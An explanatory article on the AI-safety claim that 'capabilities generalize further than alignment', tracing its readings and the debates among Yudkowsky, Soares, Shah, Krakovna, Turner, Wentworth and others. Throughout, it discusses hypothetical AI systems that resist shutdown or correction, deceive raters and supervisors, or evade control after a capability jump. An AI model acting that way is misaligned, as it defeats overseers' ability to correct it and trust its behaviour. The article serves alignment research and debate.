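# "Capabilities generalize further than alignment" as an unstated crux in debates about AI

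## What the claim says and what an unstated crux is

"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is roughly the claim that the skills an AI system learns in training will keep working in new situations, while the good values or good behaviour it learns in the same training will not. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, people who accept the claim tend to expect that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe, while people who reject it tend to be more hopeful.

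Capabilities are the things a system can do, such as writing a working program or planning a delivery route. Alignment is how well the system's aims or behavior match what its designers intended. A modern AI model gets both from training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Engineers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, give the model examples or tasks, score the results, and use an automatic procedure to repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the score. Generalization is whether something the model learned in training still works on cases that the training did not contain. Researchers call a case "out of distribution" when it is unlike the data or situations the model trained on.

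A similar everyday example is a teenager learning to drive with a parent in the passenger seat. The teenager learns to steer, brake and judge gaps, and can still do so on unfamiliar roads, in rain or in a rented van. The teenager also learns to keep to the speed limit, but on a night out with friends and no parent, drives as skilfully as ever at twenty over it. Perhaps the teenager had learned to keep to the limit only while a parent is watching. No number of supervised hours could have distinguished that from real respect for the limit, because both produce the same driving under supervision. In AI, this is called goal misgeneralization, where a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

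Many teenagers do keep to the limit when alone, so the example only illustrates what the claim means. Capability generalization means that skills still work in situations unlike those in training, and alignment generalization means that the intended values or behaviour still hold in those situations. The claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and the reverse claim is that alignment generalizes further.

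### Cruxes, stated and unstated

A belief is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the question under debate. The term came into these debates from "double crux", a method for people who disagree, developed by CFAR (the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning). The method starts from a disputed belief A, for instance that middle school students should wear uniforms. The two people then look for a second belief B that they also disagree about, such that the one who believes A would drop it on learning that B was false, and the one who denies A would accept it on learning that B was true. For uniforms, B might be that they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check, so the pair can investigate it instead of repeating their conclusions.

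One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the write-up, *Double Crux*, objected that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then A and B are logically equivalent, and it is hard to see how restating a belief in equivalent form could explain anything. The commenter is right about the logic, but the implications hold only given everything else these two people believe. A third person might accept B and still oppose uniforms because of the cost. An equivalent claim is also useful when someone can test it and nobody can test the original.

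Most beliefs come in degrees, and the method allows for that. CFAR counts it as a disagreement when one person thinks something is 60% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely, and its write-up mentions people whose view rests on eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. A looser test for a crux suits such cases. It measures how far one person's conclusion would move if they adopted the other person's answer on the suspected crux and kept all their other beliefs. The belief is a crux if the conclusion would move most of the way to the other person's, and a side issue if it would hardly move, even if they argue about it heatedly.

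An unstated crux is a belief that passes this test, that the parties disagree about, and that neither has stated as a premise. The example below uses invented numbers to show how an unstated crux affects a debate. An optimist and a pessimist are estimating the chance that an AI model will behave well in domains where nobody has tested it. Each multiplies the chance that it behaves well where people have tested it by the chance that, if so, the good behaviour carries over to the new domains.

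| Invented numbers | Behaves well where tested | Good behaviour carries over | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist, at first | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Pessimist, at first | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Optimist, after better tests | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.891 |
| Pessimist, after better tests | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

The two agree about the tests, so only their second figures differ. If they swapped those, they would also swap conclusions, which makes the second figure the crux. Better test results would not bring them closer, because the gap between their estimates is the first figure times 0.8 (the difference between 0.9 and 0.1). If excellent work by the model's developer raised the first figure to 0.99 for both, the gap would grow from 0.76 to 0.792, and perfect test results would raise it to 0.8. But if the pessimist's second figure rose from 0.1 to 0.2, with the first figure at its original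 value, the pessimist's estimate would double to 0.19.

If neither of them mentions the second figure, they predictably misunderstand each other. The optimist presents impressive new results, but the pessimist's estimate moves by only 0.004, which looks to the optimist like stubbornness. The pessimist thinks the optimist has missed the problem altogether.

The arithmetic holds the second figure fixed as test results come in, but the results could change it. A test in a domain far from anything in training is evidence about whether good behavior carries over, and an optimist might reasonably think that a long run of well-behaved models should change the pessimist's 0.1. But someone has to mention the second figure to make that argument.

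### Four readings of the claim

Bringing it up may not be enough, because people who use the slogan can mean at least four different things by it.

| Reading | The claim, so understood | The teenage driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Good values, once acquired, hold in fewer situations than skills do | Really does care about the limit, but the care gives way among friends, where the steering does not |
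| Acquisition | Training yields general skills by default but does not yield the intended values | Never cared about the limit, only about the parent's approval |
| Transition | Alignment which held earlier fails when capabilities jump | Keeps to the limit as a nervous novice and drops it on becoming good enough to drive fast |
| Difficulty | Learning human values is harder than learning to act effectively in the world | Finds it harder to grasp what considerate driving asks for than to handle the car |

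The transition reading is closest to the "sharp left turn", a scenario that Nate Soares (2022) made central to his case that alignment is hard in *A central AI alignment problem*. *Sharp Left Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities come to work across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held at earlier stages fail to carry over to the new domains.

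A person can accept one reading and reject another without contradiction. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes the optimist as arguing that if an AI has a robust motivation to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. A pessimist can grant this, and so give up the robustness reading, but still question whether the AI has a robust motivation in the first place, or only one that will break as the AI keeps learning and repeatedly changes its own concepts. Doubt that training produces robust obedience is the acquisition reading. Worry about what later learning will do to that obedience is closer to the transition reading, though in practice the two are often mixed.

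The claim that training fails to give a model the intended values is different from the claim that a later jump in capabilities destroys them. If the model never had those values, the jump has no good values to destroy and only gives the model more scope to act on the wrong ones. Such a model may have behaved well for years, so whether it was ever "aligned" depends on whether the word means good values or good behaviour. Someone who expects training to miss the intended values can also expect capabilities to grow smoothly, without a jump.

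The difficulty reading compares two learning problems. The reverse claim, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge has defended, is easiest to believe on this reading. Human writing contains a lot of information about what people want, and a model could plausibly absorb most of it well before it could run a laboratory or a company. Someone can agree with all of that and still hold the acquisition reading, because it is possible to know what people value without being moved by it, as a swindler can with a victim.

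The choice of reading also changes what counts as evidence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, and the jailbroken model keeps its skills. This supports the claim on the robustness reading, because the trained refusals failed in a situation where the skills persisted. It has little bearing on the claim under the difficulty reading, because a jailbroken model may still have learned human values easily.

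Each kind of failure also has a different remedy. If the model's good values are real but fragile, developers can train and test it across a wider range of situations. If the model learned a stand-in for the intended values, more of the familiar tests will not help much, because the model already passes them. If alignment fails when capabilities jump, developers need to watch for the jump and check alignment again when it comes.

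### An exchange under a hiring post

In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) advertised jobs on the technical AI safety team at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. An independent alignment researcher commented that applying felt hopeless. They expected to make no difference there because the team's leaders would not share their view of the alignment problem, which was essentially that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They quoted an earlier post in which Cotra wrote that she did not expect AI to become suddenly more general by stumbling on some "deep core of intelligence". She also probably did not expect a sharp left turn, though she was not totally sure she understood the idea. The commenter called this "probably our biggest crux" and added that it seemed pretty clear to them that capabilities generalize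 further than alignment.

Someone had named the claim and called it a crux. A second reader asked what it meant, and the researcher tried twice to answer, once in the style of Yudkowsky and once in the style of Soares.

The first attempt started from the idea that the universe provides a ground truth for capabilities. Arithmetic and physics are the same everywhere, so every piece of data carries some information about them, and even a false data point has causes in a lawful world. A system that starts with a rough model of reality will therefore converge on an accurate one. The researcher considers human values complex and arbitrary, a product of the particular brains that people evolved. Nobody knows how to make a system converge on an intended goal, even one as simple as maximizing the number of diamonds in the universe. Training can instil only proxies, which match the goal in familiar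 cases but differ from it elsewhere.

The second attempt was about domains. Existing systems, including GPT-4, could not yet chain actions across very different fields such as social life, programming and maintaining their own hardware. The researcher argued that training a system to behave well in separate fields gives it proxies that fit those fields, and that these proxies will fail once the system can reason abstractly and act across all of them.

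The second reader had understood the slogan in the robustness sense, that skills and accurate beliefs work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness do. "But I don't think what you've said establishes that," they wrote. They thought the argument supported a different claim, that an AI trained with human feedback on diverse tasks will by default acquire general capabilities but not robust alignment. They reasoned that few things other than real skill will score well on a varied and demanding set of tasks, whereas many properties about as simple as the intended values will score just as well as those values. (Which of the equally good solutions a training method settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some over others.) They added that the point about skill fails in simple environments, where a system can get by on memorizing. They asked whether this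 summary was accurate. "Yes, as far as I can tell," the researcher replied, adding that alignment properties did not seem convergent or universal in any way.

The second reader's diagnosis looks right. In both attempts, the proxy fails in new situations, which is probably why the slogan came so naturally. But neither attempt gives a reason to think that honesty, if a system really had it, would stop working outside the training domains.

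The exchange is a small piece of evidence, since it shows only one proponent accepting one restatement, and others may mean something else by the phrase. But it casts some doubt on whether this was the "biggest crux". In the lines the researcher quoted, Cotra doubted that there would be a sudden jump and a sharp left turn, which is the transition reading. The researcher turned out to hold the acquisition reading, and had said in the first comment that they were unsure whether AI systems' behaviour would show a discontinuous jump. Cotra could have agreed with the restated claim without contradicting the quoted lines.

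## Who has stated the claim and how far they argued for it

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known statements of the claim between November 2021 and the summer of 2022. They always gave some reason, though rarely more than a few paragraphs. Their reasons tend to support the acquisition reading, even though their conclusions describe a transition.

### Five hours into a chat with Shah

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of debates between its staff and other alignment researchers. In the last debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, tried to work out why they disagreed about the odds of catastrophe. Shah accepted that an AI able to make world-changing plans would be dangerous if the plans served a bad goal. But he thought there was a real chance that the goal would turn out good enough without much work on alignment. He suggested that a major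 crux was whether AI too narrow to be dangerous could do useful alignment research.

Shah began by proposing AI assistants that would describe the parts of a neural network in words people can understand. Yudkowsky replied that this would only provide better evidence that an AI was planning to kill everyone, not a way to stop it. Shah concluded that the usefulness of such assistants was not the crux after all. The two then discussed a story in which a scaled-up game-playing AI begins to manipulate people. Shah expected something like that to happen eventually, and decided this was not much of a crux either.

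Shah then asked why developers could not train an AI, across a wide range of situations, to do what a human would call the right thing. His improvised example was an AI that answers emails and tweets while users rate the answers. Yudkowsky objected that such training has to happen while the AI is too weak to do damage or fool its raters, and that the tasks that matter lie far outside that range. Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety on those tasks, but no strong reason to expect danger either. Yudkowsky granted that things can generalize out of distribution, since human skills had carried over from the savannah to space, but he described the actual problem this way: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

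"Optimization" here means the AI's ability to find plans that work, and "corrigibility" means its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The sentence therefore states the claim for one kind of alignment, corrigibility. Yudkowsky wrote it at 18:15, almost five hours after the chat opened. Shah immediately recognized it as the point at issue and added that he did not see why Yudkowsky expected it so strongly.

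Yudkowsky's reason was that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning. MIRI researchers had spent years trying to describe mathematically an agent that pursues a goal and lets people shut it down, but doesn't try to cause the shutdown itself, and every version had failed. Their failure is some evidence of a conflict, but weaker evidence about what training a neural network will produce. The discussion then stalled because Shah and Yudkowsky meant different things by "corrigibility". Shah meant an AI that works out what people want, while Yudkowsky meant whatever would stop an AI from resisting correction after its makers had got its goals wrong.

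The next day Soares offered a different reason. He argued that ways of thinking that bring success across many fields are implicit in nearly every problem an AI trains on, so training constantly reinforces them. The values people want it to pursue, he said, are not implicit in those problems, and training is much further removed from them. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in internet text, which AI models learn to predict, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from values. They moved on without settling this.

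Shah described training on safe tasks and hoping for the best as neither confidently safe nor confidently unsafe, so he never took the side opposite Yudkowsky, who thought it confidently unsafe. When Shah objected that this amounted to assuming the worst wherever safety was unproven, Yudkowsky compared alignment to rocketry, where the forces are so large that a designer's errors nearly always turn out badly. Shah had also said that if he adopted Yudkowsky's beliefs about how difficult alignment is, and nobody had already arranged to avoid a race, he would think "we're in trouble". This nearly meets the test for a crux, although "how difficult alignment is" covers more than this one claim.

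### Two statements from 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 21 ends with the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but only "once capabilities start to generalize far".

The item does contain an argument, which is that reality corrects false beliefs but nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The researcher under Cotra's hiring post later gave the same argument in Yudkowsky's style. Item 22 adds that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not.

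These reasons support the acquisition reading, because they explain why training might not single out the intended goal. They do not show that an AI with the intended goal would lose it as it became more capable. For that, Yudkowsky relied on other items in the list, such as item 15, where he predicted that a fast gain in capabilities would break many of the conditions for alignment at once. He called the story in item 21 "very abstract" but its conclusion "the central result". Ramana Kumar, an alignment researcher, soon complained that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had given particularly detailed arguments, so he collected the arguments for and against the claim.

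In the post that introduced the sharp left turn, Soares acknowledged that he was "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", but he then gave an example and a sketch of an argument. In the example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and the company concludes that alignment was easy.

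Then the systems become able to work well in domains far from their training. OpenMind had trained them not to persuade themselves that bad situations are unlikely. That lesson carries over because it helps with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown fails because being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal.

Soares sketched an argument that compares capabilities to a well that an AI slides into. Many kinds of training push an AI towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, whatever its aims, and no well of similar strength pulls its aims towards the ones people prefer. This part is the acquisition reading again. But he added that sliding into the capabilities well tends to break existing alignment, since a better planner sees more clearly how its trained-in restraints obstruct its goals. That is a reason for the transition reading, and it applies best to restraints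 such as accepting shutdown. One commenter thought corrigibility would generalize really badly and ordinary values tolerably, but expected principles for weighing values against each other to generalize really well, perhaps with a stronger pull than capabilities have.

Although Soares held the claim, he considered alignment a normal scientific problem rather than an extraordinarily difficult one. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the part he thought central. He said that a language model answering moral questions well would be little evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds, which he could not yet specify, without a sharp left turn. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected was already in, so anyone still sceptical would probably stay sceptical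 until it was too late.

### The sharp left turn as premises

Two months later Vika Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the scenario into separate claims. Kumar was one of the four authors. Put as premises, their breakdown runs as follows:

1. An AI's capabilities will come to work well in many domains for which nobody trained it. (Two optional additions make this more dangerous: that it happens in all domains at the same time, and that it happens in a jump rather than gradually.)
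2. Alignment techniques that worked on earlier versions of the AI will fail during this transition.
3. People will not manage to prevent the transition or to align the AI through it, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress fast enough.

If all three are true, the result is a very capable AI that is not aligned well enough to be safe.

The claim enters the argument at premise 2. Premise 1 is that capabilities carry over to new domains, premise 2 is that alignment does not, and together they make up the transition reading. Without premise 2, the AI would still become very powerful, possibly in a jump that nobody could interrupt, but it would keep whatever alignment it had. Two serious dangers would remain: the AI might have been misaligned all along, or the people in charge of a well-aligned AI might misuse it.

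Krakovna and colleagues gave the most support to premise 1 and much less to premise 2, which introduces the claim. For premise 1, they suggested, for example, that an AI might keep notes for itself and learn from them faster than it learns from training, or that one missing skill might be holding back many others. For premise 2, they cited two of Yudkowsky's items, that alignment has no simple core and that corrigibility runs counter to effective planning, and left the mechanisms for a later post.

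The claim is also worded in terms of techniques, so it could hold even if the AI's values stayed the same during the transition. For example, a technique for reading the AI's thoughts could stop working. In a follow-up that November, the group built a plan on this possibility. Developers would find an AI with good goals before the transition and then rely on it to protect those goals, so the failure of their own techniques would matter less. Most agents have reason to protect their goals, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its current ones.

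A critic of the plan answered that even if an AI kept exactly the same goals, those goals might stop producing what people want once it had more options, and that an AI abandoning its goals was never the main worry. A defender of the plan replied that an AI which really wanted to help people would ask them how to apply its goals in unfamiliar situations, and that much depended on its having good goals beforehand. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* similarly distinguishes goals from behaviour, arguing that an AI that had learned only the right behaviour could still turn lethal after the jump.

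On this view, the jump mostly exposes what training had already got wrong, and the argument rests mostly on the acquisition reading. Some defenders of the sharp left turn would disagree. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum complained that people in the field kept overlooking the part of Soares's post about specific dynamics that break alignment as capabilities generalize. Soares did describe such dynamics, but they mainly threaten the alignment of an AI whose restraints conflict with its goals. An AI whose goals were good to begin with would have less reason to drop its restraints.

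One of the four people who wrote the breakdown later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat, which requires capabilities to spread widely and people to fail to intervene, but doesn't require a sudden jump. It also requires only a weaker form of premise 2, in which, for instance, tools for reading an AI's reasoning fail to catch it deceiving people. Someone could therefore reject the transition reading and still expect a catastrophe.

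### A test for other people's plans

Soares soon used the claim to judge the rest of the field. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits* (2022), he asked whether each of more than a dozen research plans would keep an AI pursuing a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. By his count, at least nine either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He presented most of the researchers' views in imaginary dialogues, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. His discussion of two of the plans drew real replies.

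Truthful AI, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, proposed building AI systems that do not lie. In Soares's version of the plan, developers could ask a truthful AI whether it was plotting anything, and fix the problem early. He objected that this only helps if truthfulness survives the sharp left turn, and he saw no reason why it should survive more readily than any other property. He compared truthfulness with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas "truth" depends on what people believe and on which omissions count as misleading. He argued that if nobody knows how to keep an AI aimed at diamond, keeping it aimed at truth should be even harder.

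The first commenter under the post, evidently Cotton-Barratt, said that Truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. They said it might leave society better placed to deal with hard problems and might draw talented people into work that overlaps with alignment, but called asking a truthful AI for help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". The commenter accepted that Soares could criticize them for not working on the hard part, but not for missing the point. They also said that they did not see the hard part clearly and wanted to know what exactly a sharp left turn would be and whether one would happen, so they left open whether the claim is true.

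Soares presented Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's plan, concept extrapolation, in their own words. In their benchmark, an algorithm learns to classify pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so the labels could refer to either. The algorithm then receives unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It should detect that two different features could explain its labels, keep both as candidates, and ask a person which one was meant. Armstrong wanted more advanced AI to do the same, so that its goals update whenever its model of the world changes.

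This plan is meant to address the problem that the claim describes. In an email that Soares quoted, Gorman agreed that capabilities form an attractor well and that a strong understanding of human values does not come as easily, but she hoped that some of the methods for reaching that understanding would generalize. Soares thought that asking about ambiguous cases was worth doing but shallow. He thought specifying a goal helps only if developers can already make a powerful AI pursue it. The two sides agreed about what happens by default but disagreed about whether this kind of work would change it.

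Soares's verdicts depend heavily on the claim. If trained truthfulness usually carried over to new domains, a plan to train an AI to be truthful would not be ignoring a problem. He came close to acknowledging this in his reply to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. He paraphrased Hebbar as arguing that every step of training teaches an AI both how to pursue goals and which ones to pursue. Soares answered that an AI would make many of its gains outside training, just as people get much of their ability from culture and textbooks. He wrote that it was fine if Hebbar simply did not believe in the problem, and that he would like to hear why.

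### Statements since 2023

In 2023, Quintin Pope called the slogan "a common refrain" in discussions of the sharp left turn, as quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argued that the analogy with human evolution usually used to support it does not apply to AI training. He accepted that AI might improve quickly for other reasons, but expected the gains to be less general and to leave developers room to experiment. In 2024, Millidge went further and argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

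*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers, relies on the claim more than it states it. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that an AI trained to behave as its makers intend will end up wanting other things. This is the alignment half of the acquisition reading. They largely take the capability half as given, since the book is about what follows if somebody builds superintelligence. They also argue that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. This concern is about a transition, but it applies even if good values would survive the transition, because developers cannot tell from weak AIs whether the values are good.

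Other recent statements have moved in the same direction, and none of them requires a sudden jump in capabilities. In 2025, Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and reached a mostly pessimistic conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes one of the two main difficulties as ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check. The fullest recent defence of the claim is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire. It attributes much of the trouble to training itself, where developers may fail to recognize what an aligned AI would do and so reward something else.

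None of these later works records a change of mind about the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Soares kept their conclusion but put more weight on what training fails to instil. The table gives each position as of the date shown. The positions are those of individuals or small groups of authors, not the official policy of any organisation.

| Who | Position | Reading | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
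| Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI) | Holds it | Transition, argued partly from acquisition | 2021, 2022 | Shah and Yudkowsky; his 2022 list, item 21 |
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | Holds it | Transition, argued partly from acquisition | 2022 | Soares |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Rely on it | Mainly acquisition | 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Author at Goodfire | Holds it | Acquisition | 2026 | *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* |
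| Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong | Conditional: true by default, but better methods may change it | Acquisition | 2022 | Soares |
| Vika Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong | Conditional: depends on whether the AI has good goals before the jump | Transition | 2022 | Krakovna and colleagues and their follow-up |
| Steven Byrnes | Conditional: depends on autonomy and supervision; mostly pessimistic | Acquisition and transition | 2025 | His post on the sharp left turn |
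| Rohin Shah | Undecided: alignment might carry over or might not | Transition | 2021 | Shah and Yudkowsky |
| Quintin Pope | Rejects it | Transition | 2023 | Pope |
| Beren Millidge | Rejects it and holds the reverse claim | Difficulty | 2024 | His post defending the reverse claim |

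## Theoretical arguments for the claim and for its reverse

Kumar's 2022 list, compiled in a few hours, has nine arguments for the claim and seven against it. Several overlap, so the table groups them by mechanism.

| Mechanism | For the claim | Against the claim | Reading it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | General intelligence has a shorter description than alignment. The workings of the world are also simpler than what people value. | Alignment needs only a pointer to things the AI already knows. | Acquisition, difficulty |
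| Feedback | Reality corrects poor reasoning more reliably than any training process corrects unwanted goals. | Preference data corrects the AI too. Capable AI can help people supervise. | Acquisition |
| Convergence | There is essentially one way to be generally capable, and it works with almost any goal. | AI may become capable without pursuing goals. | Acquisition |
| Conflict | Effective plans get round obstacles, and correction by people is an obstacle. | Practical AI may not resemble an ideal planner. | Transition |
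| Effort and timing | Developers will put more work into capabilities. Shallow alignment techniques will break when capabilities become strong. | Capabilities will not jump in the fields that matter. | Mostly transition |
| Precedent | Human evolution, and demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. | Training on human instructions has improved capabilities and alignment together. | Depends on the case |

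### Simplicity

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two neural networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. They conclude that standard tests cannot assure us that a widely deployed, generally intelligent system is safe. Which of two equally scoring models training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias. The simplicity argument depends on the assumption that this bias favours simple solutions, and on the claim that general intelligence is simple while human values are not.

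"Simple" here means short to describe. In the usual idealization, a model's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour, and its starting probability is proportional to 2^(−description length). Each extra bit halves that probability.

Suppose the intended values take 30 bits more to describe than a rival goal, such as doing whatever the human raters will approve of, and both goals earn the same score. The intended values then start 2^30 times less likely than the rival, or about a billion to one behind. Further training can change those odds. If raters reward a piece of behaviour that is twice as likely under the intended values as under the rival, that example doubles the odds in favour of the intended values. After n independent examples of this kind, the odds are

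intended values : rival = 2^(n − 30) : 1

After thirty examples, the two goals are equally likely, and after forty, the odds favour the intended values by about a thousand to one. But examples on which both goals lead to the same behaviour don't change the odds, however many there are.

Thirty such examples is very few by the standards of modern training. Even if only one example in ten thousand separated the two goals, a dataset of 300,000 would contain about thirty that did. A longer description is therefore a weak obstacle to learning a goal when the data contain examples that separate it from the shorter one.

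Mistakes by the raters are more serious. Suppose every example separates the goals, but raters sometimes reward a flattering answer over an honest one, and each such mistake halves the odds of the intended values instead of doubling them. If the raters get 60 of every 100 examples right, the odds double a net 20 times per 100 examples and become even after about 150. If they get only 40 right, more training lowers the odds, by a factor of about a million for every 100 examples.

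The most important examples are the hardest to supply because they involve situations where an AI could do real damage. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if given the chance. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. An AI that recognizes the pretence may learn only how to behave in pretend scenarios, and then the examples no longer distinguish between the two goals.

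The calculation is also idealized because description length depends on the language used. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed 30 bits. A language with a single word for "what people value" would make the description of the intended values very short. For a neural network, the relevant language is probably the set of concepts it has already learned.

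Kumar's version of that reply is that capability requires a lot of knowledge, while alignment requires only a pointer to part of it. He compared this to GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to train further to write summaries. A model that predicts human writing well has presumably learned a good deal about what people care about, and the natural abstraction hypothesis (the idea that different minds studying the same world converge on similar concepts) gives some reason to expect its concepts to resemble human ones. If the model has a million concepts, about 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, however complicated, because 2^20 is about a million.

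This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks human values are too complicated for an AI to learn, but it only partly answers the acquisition reading. The same 20 bits could just as well pick out "what the raters approve of", which the model also needs to understand. The pointer removes the rival's billion-to-one advantage and puts the two on equal terms, so the outcome then depends on which of them the raters' choices favour. A commenter who discussed these arguments with one of their authors agreed that language models probably already have a decent sense of human values, but thought it was not connected to their actions in the right way, and suspected that current training teaches many special cases instead.

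### Feedback

According to the feedback argument, which Yudkowsky gave in item 21, capabilities improve because false beliefs are corrected by contact with reality, but developers have to supply the examples that favour good values.

The 2026 Goodfire post develops this by looking at what happens when training goes slightly wrong, as it nearly always does. Data contain mislabelled examples, software contains bugs, and an AI finds strategies that no engineer considered. Capabilities tend to survive these problems. If developers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it would do badly on the weather but would still gain knowledge. Even an AI that learns to deceive its supervisor may become more capable by doing so. This fits the convergence argument on Kumar's list and Soares's comparison of capabilities to a well.

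The author expects values to fare worse. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort questioning whether to solve ten million calculus problems in a row. An AI with a stranger goal, more compatible with doing the calculus, would then score slightly higher. Raters may also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. In both cases training selects against good values on familiar tasks, before the AI meets anything new, which makes this a strong form of the acquisition reading.

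Kumar's list includes the direct reply that developers also train models on data about human preferences. Training therefore corrects a model that behaves badly just as it corrects one that reasons badly, and the two kinds of correction seem about equally strong. Companies already put a lot of effort into data that describe safe behaviour, and better models could help them produce more. One commenter objected that only the training score corrects the model, and that this score does not capture what people want. For instance, an AI could raise its score by deceiving the raters.

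John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that none of Kumar's nine arguments quite captured the main one, though the feedback argument came closest. He granted that it is easy to find a rough stand-in for good behaviour, such as human approval, but expected it to fail once an AI optimized for it strongly enough. He objected to the usual response, that developers will notice the failures and fix them, because whatever they look at to decide whether something has gone wrong is itself a feedback signal. In his view it is also a poor one, because people often cannot tell that a problem has occurred even in hindsight. He concluded that aligning a strong optimizer must ultimately rest on something other than feedback, though he did not take this to prove that alignment is impossible.

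Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that a reward changes the AI by strengthening whatever ways of thinking came before it, and that the AI doesn't have to want the reward. If developers penalize an AI each time they catch it lying, it may learn to be honest in situations where a person would lie, or it may learn something completely alien. He thought it was more useful to ask which rewards produce which ways of thinking, and that a reward could produce the desired ones even if it wasn't safe to maximize. He pointed to people, who learn from reward but generally don't spend their lives trying to maximize it.

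Turner made a similar point about tic-tac-toe, which other participants had offered as a case where a reward captures what the designer wants. The program gets +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins and 0 otherwise. Turner replied that a program could in principle earn a perfect score by tampering with its own reward, or by playing perfectly in training and doing something terrible afterwards. Nobody worries about this, because in practice training on that reward produces a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Turner concluded that the reward alone does not determine what the program will do, and that whether a reward "captures" human wishes is the wrong question.

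Wentworth answered that he meant the signal designers rely on when they look at the AI and decide whether to change its training, not the reward. After they talked in person, Turner agreed that developers cannot solve alignment by treating the AI's thinking as a black box, checking whether it does good things and adjusting the training until it does, and that they would need a substantial theory to interpret what they saw. But he considered this a very different claim from Wentworth's original comment, and still did not think the comment had expressed it reasonably.

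Turner and Wentworth both seem right about the version they were defending. As Turner argued, an imperfect reward might well produce good values, and anyone who assumes that an AI will want its reward has left out a step in the argument. Wentworth's concern was that developers still have to find out whether the AI's values are good. Good results are usually enough to confirm capabilities, because a program that works has achieved what its developers wanted, whatever was going on inside it. Good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence of an AI's values.

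Kumar also lists the hope that AI will help people supervise it. In one proposal, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge the next AI. Supervisors also have some advantages, such as being able to inspect a model's internal workings and test it in simulations. Wentworth thought such supervision could work as the main strategy only if protecting people from deception is easier than deceiving them in nearly every case, because a hostile optimizer would seek out the exceptions. A more hopeful commenter replied that people are inconsistent mostly in borderline cases, where mistakes are not catastrophic. They would reliably say they don't want to be killed if they understood what a plan involved, and debate is meant to help them understand. The usefulness of feedback therefore depends a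 lot on whether people can understand the plans of an AI more capable than they are.

### Self-correction

Feedback can continue after training ends. The Goodfire post gives the example of a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a false rule from its training data, that the answer almost always begins with a 2. Later the model uses a logarithm while designing a suspension bridge, and the code that depends on it doesn't compile or the simulated bridge does badly in a storm. The model looks for the mistake, finds the bad logarithm and calculates it again without the rule. It can do this without supervision as long as its goal is a bridge that works.

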